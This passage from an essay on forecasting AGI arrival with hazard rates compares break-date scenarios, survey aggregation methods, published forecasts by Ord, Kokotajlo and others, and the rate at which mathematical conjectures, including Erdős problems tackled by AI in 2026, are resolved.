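| 2030 | 8.94% | 1.79% | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| 2035 | 7.32% | 1.46% | 51.2 | 28.8 |
| 2039 | 6.39% | 1.28% | 56.4 | 23.6 |
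| 2045 | 5.36% | 1.07% | 50.2 | 29.8 |
| 2060 | 3.83% | 0.77% | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| No break | 2.17% | 2.17% | 24.6 | 55.4 |

The chance of AGI by 2039 is highest when the break comes at the end of 2039. Up to that point, each year the break moves later adds one high-hazard year to the period through 2039. Both rates have to fall a little to keep the total probability at 80%, but the extra year more than makes up for it. Moving the break past 2039 still lowers both rates but adds high-hazard years only after 2039, so the chance of AGI by 2039 falls.

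A break today or at the end of 2100 has no effect, because it leaves one constant hazard rate for the whole period. Between those dates, the effect peaks with a break in 2039 only because the question is about 2039. For the chance of AGI by 2050, it would peak with a break at the end of 2050.

The peak also depends on holding the total fixed. If the forecaster instead keeps the two rates at 6.39% and 1.28%, a break at the end of 2030 gives a 31.0% chance by 2039 and 68.3% by 2100. Moving the break to 2045 raises these to 56.4% and 85.3%. Delaying the drop can then only make AGI more likely, so forecasters who argue about the date of a slowdown should say whether they are holding the rates or the total fixed.

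The pattern reverses if the hazard rate rises fivefold and the total chance of AGI by 2100 is 80%. The chance of AGI by 2039 is then 20.0% if the rise comes at the end of 2030, 6.4% if it comes at the end of 2039 and 6.9% if it comes in 2045.

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, gives figures that help judge whether a drop to a fifth around 2030 is realistic. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Even at maximum output, it might supply only enough of them to raise chip production by 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, computing power for AI would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. On a logarithmic scale, that is between a quarter and nearly two-fifths of the old pace.

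80,000 Hours expects that two years' worth of progress would then take three to five years, or five to seven if the research workforce also stops growing quickly. If the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress, it would fall by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5, which is less than a fivefold drop. With a threefold drop at the end of 2030 and the same 80% total, AGI has a 33.8% chance of arriving by 2039, about nine points more than under a constant hazard.

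### Total, jump ratio or break date?

The chance of AGI by 2039 depends on all three inputs. The table varies the total and the jump ratio and keeps the break fixed at the end of 2039.

| AGI by end of 2100 | Hazard rises fivefold | Hazard constant | Hazard drops to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8% | 11.5% | 30.1% |
| 80% | 6.4% | 24.6% | 56.4% |
| 95% | 11.5% | 40.9% | 78.7% |

Over these ranges, the jump ratio has the largest effect on the chance of AGI by 2039. With the total chance of AGI by 2100 held at 80%, changing the ratio from a fivefold rise to a fivefold drop adds 50 percentage points. Raising the total from 50% to 95% under a constant hazard adds 29 points. Moving the break date between 2030 and 2045, with a fivefold drop, changes the 2039 chance by at most 16 points. A forecaster using a constant hazard would need a total of 99.1% to match the 56.4% chance by 2039 that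 the fivefold drop produces from a total of 80%.

Whether the jump ratio or the total matters more depends on how unsure the forecaster is about each. A range from a fivefold rise to a fivefold drop is wide, because one end is 25 times the other. If the forecaster is confident that the hazard will at most double or halve, the jump ratio produces a range of only 24 points, less than the 29 from the total. The break date ranks last in either case, since it matters only if the hazard jumps. If the hazard halves instead of dropping fivefold, moving the break date between 2030 and 2045 changes the 2039 figure by less than nine points.

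If a forecaster starts from a near-term estimate, the chance by 2100 depends almost entirely on the ratio, as the range from 50% to nearly 100% showed.

### What a median hides

A median fixes only the date on which the cumulative hazard reaches 0.693. The hazard may have built up early or late before that date, and it can take any value afterwards. Both forecasts in the next table have a median at the end of 2045 and a fivefold jump in the hazard at the end of 2039.

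| | Hazard rises fivefold | Hazard drops to a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Rate to 2039 | 1.61% | 4.88% |
| Rate from 2040 | 8.06% | 0.98% |
| Probability reaches 10% in | 2033 | 2029 |
| AGI by end of 2039 | 18.9% | 47.0% |
| AGI by end of 2100 | 99.4% | 70.8% |
| Probability reaches 90% in | 2065 | 2210 |

The forecast in which the hazard drops makes AGI by 2039 two and a half times as likely as the forecast in which it rises, and makes a world without AGI in 2101 nearly fifty times as likely. The median would serve someone preparing for AGI "around 2045" equally badly in both forecasts, but for opposite reasons. With a rising hazard, most of the probability falls within about twenty years of the median, whereas with a falling hazard AGI could easily come before preparations have started or after everyone involved has died.

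Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that if a forecaster says "4 years", almost everyone will hear something like three to five years, even when the forecaster gives a 10% chance to the event happening in the first year and 10% to it taking more than 25. He adds that most people treat the named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

Cancer researchers face this problem with treatments that help a minority of patients for a very long time. In one trial of pembrolizumab for lung cancer, 15.5% of patients were alive after five years. *Which Metrics Are Appropriate to Describe the Value of New Cancer Therapies?* pointed out in 2015 that median survival doesn't reflect how long such patients live, because it depends only on when half of the patients have died. Latimer and Adler explain that policy makers instead base funding decisions on average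 survival time, which is the area under the survival curve.

The average wait for AGI is 22 years in the forecast where the hazard rises and 64 years in the one where it drops, assuming the later rate continues forever. That assumption makes the average a poor summary. Most of the 64 years comes from the distant tail, about which the forecaster knows least, and even a 1% chance that AGI never arrives would make the average infinite.

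Two probabilities, one for 2039 and one for 2100, are more useful because they determine the average hazard in each period. A median with a probability for 2100 is nearly as good in some cases. For example, the constant hazard and the narrower lognormal curve both have a median of 2058 and reach 80% by 2100. They give AGI a 24.6% and an 18.5% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2039. That gap is about six points, compared with 28 points between the two forecasts that shared only a median.

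In a large survey of AI researchers, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Analysts then have to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers. The answers limit the curve's shape between the three pairs, but the analyst chooses its shape beyond the last one.

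## What hazards do published forecasts imply?

Forecasters usually publish the years by which AGI has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having arrived, or the probability that it arrives by a certain year, rather than a hazard rate. Any two such points determine the average hazard between them, and three show whether the hazard rises or falls.

### From probabilities to hazards

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a probability p₁ of arriving by one date and p₂ of arriving by another date n years later. The survival probability falls from 1 − p₁ to 1 − p₂. Because survival is e^(−H), the logarithm of the ratio is the cumulative hazard added between the two dates, and dividing by n gives the yearly average:

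average hazard = ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)] ÷ n

For example, a forecast might give a 30% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036 and a 60% chance by the end of 2046. Each decade has 30 percentage points of probability, but the hazard rises from 3.6% a year in the first to 5.6% in the second.

The formula is sensitive to rounding when probabilities are close to 100%. If the probability of AGI is 50% by one date and 95% by twenty years later, the hazard between the two dates averages 11.5% a year. If the later figure is 99%, the average hazard is 19.6% a year, and if it is 100%, the hazard is infinite.

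### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers about two milestones. The first is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is reached when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both are more demanding than AGI, because they include physical work and require machines to beat humans rather than match them.

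Adamczewski combined the two questions and took the median of the respondents' curves, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Earlier analysts had analyzed the milestones separately and averaged the respondents' probabilities. The table converts all three results, counting from the end of 2023. The last two columns assume that the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2026 and that the hazard is constant between the published points.

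| Milestone and method | 20%, 50% and 80% by | Hazard up to the 20% date | Hazard from 20% to 50% | Hazard from 50% to 80% | Points in 2027–2039 | Points in 2040–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both combined, median | 2048, 2073, 2103 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 11.0 | 66.5 |
| All tasks, mean | 2031, 2047, 2110 | 2.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 31.2 | 43.6 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051, 2110, 2843 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 9.8 | 34.7 |

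The hazard more than triples in the first row and falls in the other two, although all three rows summarise the same survey. A reader who has seen only one of these curves could easily conclude that AI researchers expect the hazard to rise or fall, depending on the curve.

The aggregate forecast depends much more on how individual forecasts are combined than on which curve is fitted to each person's answers. Earlier analysts used a gamma curve, which has two parameters and so usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski replaced it with curves that can, and the aggregate barely changed. Individual forecasts can change a lot, however. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the gamma curve turned this into 99.98%, which makes the average hazard nearly four times as high as the answer implied. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median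 is a better way to combine forecasts than the mean.

The wording of the questions also matters. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, while the other half gave the probability of reaching it within fixed numbers of years. The next table applies the formula to the median answer to each question.

| Milestone | Respondents gave | Median answers | Hazard in each successive period |
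|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Years | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 2.1%, 3.9%, 5.4% |
| All tasks | Probabilities | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 | 1.1%, 2.5%, 1.7% |
| All occupations | Years | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0.3%, 2.0%, 5.4% |
| All occupations | Probabilities | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 | 0%, 0.2%, 0.3% |

Respondents who named years implied a steeply rising hazard for both milestones. They had to say when the milestone would be 90% likely, and the typical answer was only 30 years after the 50% date. Respondents who gave probabilities never had to name such a date, and their answers implied a hazard that stayed low.

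The gap between tasks and occupations is even harder to explain as a real belief about AI. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two milestones should fall close together. But the average hazard over the first 50 years is 4.6% a year for tasks when people named years and 0.2% a year for occupations when they gave probabilities, a 22-fold difference.

Individual researchers also disagree widely about the hazard. In Adamczewski's combined results, the middle half of respondents put the probability by 2048 between 1% and 60%, which implies an average hazard of between 0.04% and 3.7% a year.

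These answers predate reasoning models. Ord notes that the forecasts for all tasks had already shortened by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Cutting every wait by 30% multiplies the hazard by about 1.4.

### A falling hazard that nobody holds

When people disagree about the level of the hazard, averaging their probabilities produces a hazard that falls over time, for the same reason that a single forecaster's mixed beliefs do. Suppose three people believe AGI has a constant hazard of 20%, 3% and 0.3% a year respectively. The hazard of their averaged forecast is 7.8% at the end of 2026, 2.2% at the end of 2039 and 0.6% at the end of 2100, even though none of them expects the hazard to fall.

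Taking the median of their probabilities avoids this, because the person with the 3% hazard is in the middle at every date. Under the median forecast, AGI has a 32.3% chance of arriving by 2039 and an 89.1% chance by 2100, compared with 42.9% and 69.7% under the mean. Adamczewski found the same pattern, with the median below the mean at first and above it later, for both of the broad milestones and all four of the occupations he examined, from truck driver to AI researcher.

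The mean also hardly changes with differences between extreme forecasts, such as one person giving 0.1% instead of 1%. Adamczewski compared it with the geometric mean of odds, which gives such differences much more weight. The two roughly agreed only after he replaced every probability below 10% with 10% and every one above 90% with 90%. He thinks this throws away a lot of information, particularly as half of the respondents had to name dates for exactly those two probabilities.

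The median can also mislead, because if people's probability curves cross, a different person may be in the middle at each date. The hazard implied by the median can then bend where no individual's hazard does. This is a real risk for the occupations question, where one large group of answers for 2080 and 2100 is near 0% and another is near 100%.

A falling hazard is still right for someone who defers to all three people and doesn't know which to believe. But it is a mistake to report the averaged curve as what experts think will happen to AI research.

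### Ord and Kokotajlo

A single person's forecast avoids the problem of pooling different people's forecasts. Ord's forecast for transformative AI, made in early 2026, gives a 10% chance within 3 years, about 20% within 5, 50% by 2038 and 90% within 100 years. These probabilities imply a hazard of 3.5% a year for the first three years, 5.9% for the next two, 6.7% from then until 2038 and 1.8% for the rest of the 100 years.

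The rise in the hazard between the third and fifth years depends on how "about 20%" is interpreted, but the overall shape doesn't. Leaving out that figure gives a hazard of 6.5% a year from the third year to 2038, still nearly twice the initial hazard and more than three times the later one. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, Ord's figures imply about a 50% chance that it arrives in 2027 to 2039 and a 33% chance that it arrives in 2040 to 2100.

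Ord also describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast is for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work, which is a higher bar for ability than AGI. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution into US presidential terms and adds that about 10% of the probability lies more than 25 years away.

| Period | Points | Points per year | Average hazard per year |
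|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 to January 2029 | 28 | 10.0 | 12% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35 | 8.8 | 17% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13 | 3.3 | 11% |
| January 2037 to about 2051 | 14 | 1.0 | 6% |

The points per year fall from each period to the next, while the hazard rises at first. From the second period to the third, the points fall by 63% and the hazard by 35%. On these figures, Kokotajlo's hazard is still as high as Ord's peak if AGI has not arrived by 2037, even though Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI very soon.

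### The AI Futures Project's forecasts in 2026

Kokotajlo has since moved his forecasts earlier. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave three dates for a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10%, 50% and 90% by | Hazard up to the 10% date | Hazard from 10% to 50% | Hazard from 50% to 90% |
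|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027, November 2027, April 2030 | 25% | 71% | 67% |
| Halstead | January 2027, January 2029, January 2050 | 25% | 29% | 7.7% |
| Lifland | June 2027, January 2030, October 2070 | 13% | 23% | 3.9% |

A hazard of 71% a year means about an even chance within the year. Kokotajlo and Halstead give the same 10% date, but Kokotajlo's hazard stays close to its peak until at least April 2030, while Halstead's falls by almost three-quarters after his median.

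Halstead's reasons for the fall have more to do with the model than with AI research. The AI Futures Project's model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because of "unknown unknowns". The cut lowers the hazard between those dates from about 22% a year to 14%. Lifland also moved his dates later, to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Forecasters who doubt a model in this way put more probability on distant dates, which lowers the later hazard even if they expect no slowdown.

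Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 at the end of 2025 to mid-2028 in an April update by the AI Futures Project, and then to November 2027 in August. The average hazard up to the median therefore tripled in eight months, from about 18% a year to 55%. Changes in modelling can also move such forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a better model of how AI automates research had by itself shifted the median for full coding automation by three to five years, more than new evidence had.

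The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50%, which implies an average hazard of 29% a year. A 50% chance by the end of 2027 requires an average hazard of 61% a year from 10 November.

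The authors give a 35% to 65% probability that AI will outperform top experts before 2028, which corresponds to a hazard of 38% to 92% a year. Kokotajlo's distribution by presidential term uses the same milestone. Even the lower hazard is about three times the 12% a year that Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implied for the period up to January 2029.

The dates for the superhuman researcher vary with the method. Simple extrapolations give medians between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the authors kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate for November, the median was February 2027. But before the METR report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. That makes the model weak support for a precise date, and the authors say they could not reach strong conclusions about where it went wrong.

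All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The AI Futures Project had been unclear about this condition until it stated it explicitly in August, so the condition may account for part of the change since early 2026. Because the hazards are so high, the delay of three and a half to five months that Lifland expects from Amodei's proposed waiting period would reduce a 50% chance of expert-level AI before 2028 to between 36% and 40%. A forecast of what will actually happen has to include the chance of such a rule.

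### Two steps with different hazards

Critics of the November forecast mostly accept that AI research has sped up. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. If this means 45% by the end of 2027 and 80% a year later, the hazard is 53% a year at first and then about 100%. Mowshowitz therefore gives 2027 a lower probability than the AI Futures Project does, but still expects a very high hazard that rises the next year. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel had earlier predicted that the yearly probability would fall sharply after that year.

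Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a more fundamental objection, arguing that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research but has no bearing on the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. People who expect AGI to take a long time often accept that AI research may be automated soon, but think the next step depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not studied it closely.

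Suppose the first step has a 50% chance of happening in 2027 and its hazard then stays the same. If the second step has a hazard of 2 a year, it takes six months on average, and expert-level AI has a 30.7% chance of arriving in 2027 and is almost certain to arrive by 2039. If the second step has a hazard of 5% a year, the chance is 1.4% in 2027, 43.7% by 2039 and 97.3% by 2100. Two people who agree completely about METR's report can therefore differ by more than 50 percentage points on whether expert-level AI will arrive by 2039.

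Halstead builds a fairly short second stage, from an Automated Coder to expert-level AI, into his forecast. He caps this stage at ten, five or two years in three-quarters of his simulations, to allow for AI that speeds up chip design and production. He sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, because real research may contain delays that the model lacks. Someone who shares Tadepalli's doubts would remove most of the caps.

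### A panel with a condition attached

Other forecasters expect AGI much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported the results of a panel polled in April and May. Its milestone was AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.)

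Both dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, so the hazard depends on the probability P that a person gives to that assumption. The unconditional chance of arrival is P/2 by the stated median and P by the end of 2100. The table uses the experts' date of 2050 and counts from the end of 2026.

| Chance of arrival by 2100 | Hazard to end of 2050 | Hazard from 2051 to 2100 | Chance by end of 2039 |
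|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 14.4% |
| 80% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 24.2% |
| 95% | 2.7% | 4.7% | 29.5% |

The threshold between a falling and a rising hazard is a little below 80% for the experts' date and about 86% for the superforecasters'. Dropping the condition and treating 2050 as the ordinary median gives an average hazard of 2.9% up to that year, higher than in any row of the table.

The Metaculus community's forecast is closer to that of the AI Futures Project. Its July 2026 median of November 2030 for "general AI" implies an average hazard of 16% a year up to that date. A chart by 80,000 Hours shows that the average wait for AGI expected by Metaculus forecasters fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. If those waits are treated as medians, they correspond to hazards of 1.4% and 14% a year.

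The recent record favours the higher hazards, at least for the next few years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. If the same error applied to their AGI forecasts, the right hazard would be between one third of the hazard they imply and the full amount. Todd's comparison covers too short a period to test anyone's hazard for the middle of the century.

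### Do forecasters disagree about the level or the shape?

Ord and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the level of the hazard. According to Ord's summary, Kokotajlo's 10%, 50% and 90% dates in early 2026 were about 1, 4 and 25 years away. Ord's were 3, 12 and 100 years away, three to four times as far away at each probability.

| Forecaster | Hazard up to the 10% date | Hazard from 10% to 50% | Hazard from 50% to 90% |
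|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 10.5% | 19.6% | 7.7% |
| Ord | 3.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

If one forecast is the same as another but with every waiting time multiplied by c, its hazard after t years is h(t/c)/c, where h is the other forecast's hazard. Its peak is therefore 1/c as high and comes c times later. Ord noticed that the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs looked like stretched versions of one another, although their medians were far apart.

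The later a forecaster's median is, the later their hazard seems to peak. If these forecasters expected a shortage of chips to lower the hazard around 2030, their hazards should all drop at about that date, whatever their medians. The pattern fits uncertainty about how hard AGI is better than a break at a particular date, although a few rounded points per person aren't enough to establish why the hazards fall. Ord argues that anyone facing so much disagreement among experts should hold a broad distribution, and suggests that a mix of the three 2023 forecasts would be a reasonable choice. Such a mix would also make the later hazard fall.

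Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August forecasts for the Automated Coder, by contrast, differ in shape. Kokotajlo's hazard is about three times Lifland's between each forecaster's 10% and 50% dates, and 17 times Lifland's between their 50% and 90% dates. These periods cover different calendar years for the two forecasters. Kokotajlo's published dates also end in April 2030, so they don't show what he would think if 2035 arrived without an Automated Coder.

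Surveys could find this out by asking for a hazard directly. For example, they could ask how likely AGI would be to arrive in the 2040s if it had not arrived by the end of 2039. The median answer would describe what respondents expect of that decade, without the fall in the hazard that comes from averaging people who disagree. The question would also make someone who gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2039 consider the other 5%, in which some of their present beliefs about AI have turned out to be wrong.

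## What evidence could tell one hazard shape from another?

Years without AGI do little to distinguish a hazard that will rise from one that will fall. Of the two forecasts that give AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, one has a hazard five times higher before 2040 than afterwards, and the other has a hazard five times higher afterwards. If a forecaster finds them equally likely at the end of 2026 and AGI has not arrived by some later date, they should compare how probable each forecast made that outcome.

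| AGI still absent at end of | Survival, hazard rises | Survival, hazard falls | Odds for the rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 98.0% | 77.5% | 1.27 to 1 |
| 2039 | 93.6% | 43.6% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 2060 | 55.0% | 33.3% | 1.65 to 1 |
| 2100 | 20% | 20% | 1 to 1 |

Four years without transformative AI raise the probability of the rising-hazard forecast from 50% to 56%, and thirteen raise it to 68%. From 2040 that forecast has the higher hazard, so each further year without transformative AI lowers its probability, which is back to 50% by the end of the century.

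Non-arrival is weak evidence because neither forecast makes AGI very likely to arrive in any one year. If a forecast gives AGI a probability p of arriving in some period and it doesn't arrive, the odds shift against that forecast by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), even if the rival forecast gave arrival no chance. The falling hazard gives AGI a 22.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, so the factor is at most 1.29. A factor of 20 would require a forecast that gave AGI at least a 95% chance of arriving.

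Years without AGI are also evidence only about the hazard in those years. A constant hazard of 0.51% fits thirteen years without AGI exactly as well as the rising hazard does, but it implies a 31% chance of AGI by 2100 instead of 80%. AGI arriving by the end of 2030 would be much stronger evidence, favouring the falling hazard by 11 to 1, but it would come too late to help forecast AGI's arrival.

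### How long conjectures stay open

Hazards are easier to study when the event happens many times. Mathematical conjectures are a convenient case because researchers can often find out when someone posed a conjecture and whether anyone has settled it.

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes a study by the research group AI Impacts. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when they were proposed and resolved. It updated the list in 2020. The conjectures are in a spreadsheet, and the write-up doesn't give their number. The group used the dates to draw a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of conjectures still open at each age. If n conjectures are still open at some age and one is resolved, the curve drops by 1/n of its current height. Unsolved conjectures are included in n up to their present age.

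An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely. This half-life implies a constant hazard of 0.59% a year, or about 1 in 170, which matches the figure in Davidson's reference class.

The list contains only conjectures that people remember, which can distort the estimated hazard rate in either direction. Bergal suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the rate look too high. But the rate could also look too low, because the hardest conjectures may be the most famous.

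Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also started from Wikipedia and found dates for 144 conjectures, 60 solved and 84 open. Their best estimate of the hazard was 1% a year, 1.7 times the AI Impacts figure. They tried four families of curves, including the lognormal, whose hazard rises and then falls, and found no significant difference in fit. Sixty solutions were therefore too few to tell a constant hazard from one that changes.

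Hisano and Sornette also found signs that many conjectures were missing from the data, probably ones solved within a few years or decades, before they became famous. The number of conjectures had also grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population, so the amount of effort behind the data kept changing. They concluded that the data were too sparse and unstable for a meaningful answer.

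Their one forecast shows how easily a hazard rate can be misused. They gave the P versus NP problem, a famous question about the limits of efficient computation, a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. A 1% annual hazard gives that figure over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed. But the problem was still open in January 2012, and over the remaining years the same hazard gave only about a 12% chance.

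### Did the hazard jump in 2026?

2026 looks like the start of a new era for mathematics. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), it was the first historically significant proof by an AI model. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra followed in July, and solutions to ten more problems in August.

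The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. In December, an Anthropic model constructed a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

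A list of solved problems isn't enough to calculate a hazard rate, because it leaves out the problems that stayed open. The best data come from a list of open problems that a mathematician chose in advance. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of Erdős's problems, picked those he judged hardest and most interesting from the 652 that were still open. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) turned them into 68 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

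If a quarter of the problems on a list are solved in two to three months, the hazard is between 1.2 and 1.8 a year. At the 0.59% to 1% a year estimated from Wikipedia's conjectures, we would have expected fewer than 0.2 solutions in that time. Taken at face value, these rates give a jump ratio between 120 and 300.

The new rate is based on 17 events, so chance could make it wrong by a factor of about 1.7. The old rate is a bigger problem because it comes from different conjectures. Bloom's list can't provide an old rate because he chose only problems that were still open in August 2026. The list therefore contains no earlier solutions, which would make the old rate zero and the jump infinite. A fair comparison needs a similar list from, say, 2015, including the problems that people solved in the next ten years.

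It is also unclear whether the higher rate will last. In Adamczewski and Bloom's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures with one attempt and a $300 budget for each, while four other models solved none. With extra attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five. It solved one of these in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others. A new model seems to quickly solve most of the problems it can solve and make little progress on the rest. OpenAI's October release then solved many of the listed problems at once, so the 17 solutions are far from independent.

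The next year should show whether this was a single sweep. If the hazard stays at 1.2 a year, only about 15 of the remaining 51 conjectures will be open at the end of October 2027, compared with about 50 if it returns to 1% a year.

### Why solved problems overstate the jump

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that "successes are announced and failures are not". When OpenAI published its ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The company disclosed more in October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, of which it counted 63% as fully solved.

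The share of problems solved depends heavily on who counts them. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) searched 32,944 mathematics papers from March to August 2026 for disclosures that AI had contributed to the mathematics. Those papers named 717 open problems, of which 510 were fully solved, according to the papers' authors. The table compares these results with three sets of problems where the number of attempts is known, including one from a Google DeepMind team that Quanta Magazine describes.

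| Problems counted | Number | Fully solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems given to DeepMind's agent, reported in May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Bloom's list, one attempt each by GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Problems given to OpenAI's model, reported in October | About 4,000 | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Problems named in AI-assisted papers | 717 | 510 | 71% |

The last figure is so high mainly because mathematicians write papers about problems they have solved. None of the four figures is a hazard rate, since calculating one also requires knowing how long the problems were at risk.

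Some problems that AI appears to solve were already solved in an earlier era. On Christmas Day 2025, two enthusiasts posted an AI proof of Erdős Problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. In January 2026, DeepMind reported settling 13 of 700 problems listed as open, but nine of the 13 turned out to have old, forgotten solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate. A hazard model should date those nine solutions to the years when mathematicians first found them.

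Even a public database of over a thousand Erdős problems can't show whether the rate of solving them rose. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists 685 of 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025, which leaves 420 solved. By August 2026, 565 were solved and 652 open. The solved total had risen by 16 a month, compared with fewer than six changes of status a month from January 2024 to August 2025. But the database had also grown by 112 problems, some of which may have been solved before they were added. If all 112 were, only 33 problems went from open to solved, fewer than four a month, and the rate fell.

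Updates also lag behind events. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) shows 576 solved problems on 17 October, only 11 more than in August, although OpenAI had released its results on 6 October.

To estimate the jump, researchers would need a list of problems that they fixed before trying AI on it, with the year each problem was posed, the date of any solution and a log of serious attempts. They would also need a matching list from an earlier decade, and they would have to keep both lists unchanged afterwards, which is hard. Epoch AI has removed several problems from another of its lists, which now has 50, because they proved too minor or too hard to check. In September it also added a separate label for joint solutions by humans and AI, some of which it had previously credited to humans alone. Its *FrontierMath* page logs these changes, so others can at least correct for them.

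The rate at which conjectures are resolved clearly changed, though the size of the jump is uncertain, and the older data showed no sign of it. A forecaster who had fitted a curve to those data in 2012 or 2020 would have expected about one in a hundred conjectures to be resolved in 2026. The hazard for AGI might also jump after decades in which a constant rate fitted the record well. The mathematical results don't show that it already has. Mathematics is unusually easy to train and test AI on because a computer can check a proof, and AGI also has to do work that can't be checked this way.

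### Other ambitious technologies

There is much less data on the history of other technologies, though that history might seem a closer comparison. Davidson's 11 projects, with a median of 75 years, all succeeded, and including only successes distorts the shape of the hazard as well as its level.

Suppose many projects began a century ago, each with a constant hazard of 1/300 a year. About 28% of them would have succeeded by now, after 47 years on average. Among these successes, the hazard appears to rise from 1.2% a year at the start to 2.2% after 50 years and 10% after 90, because the group includes only projects that succeeded within the century. A historian who looked only at successes would wrongly conclude that a breakthrough becomes more likely the longer a project runs.

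Projects that are still running can enter the data the same way as unsolved conjectures. Davidson counted about ten such attempts in 2020. Abandoned projects are harder to include, because there may be no record of when work started or stopped. Standard methods also assume that abandoned projects had prospects as good as those of the projects that remain. People often give up because a project looks hopeless, so the estimated hazard comes out too high.

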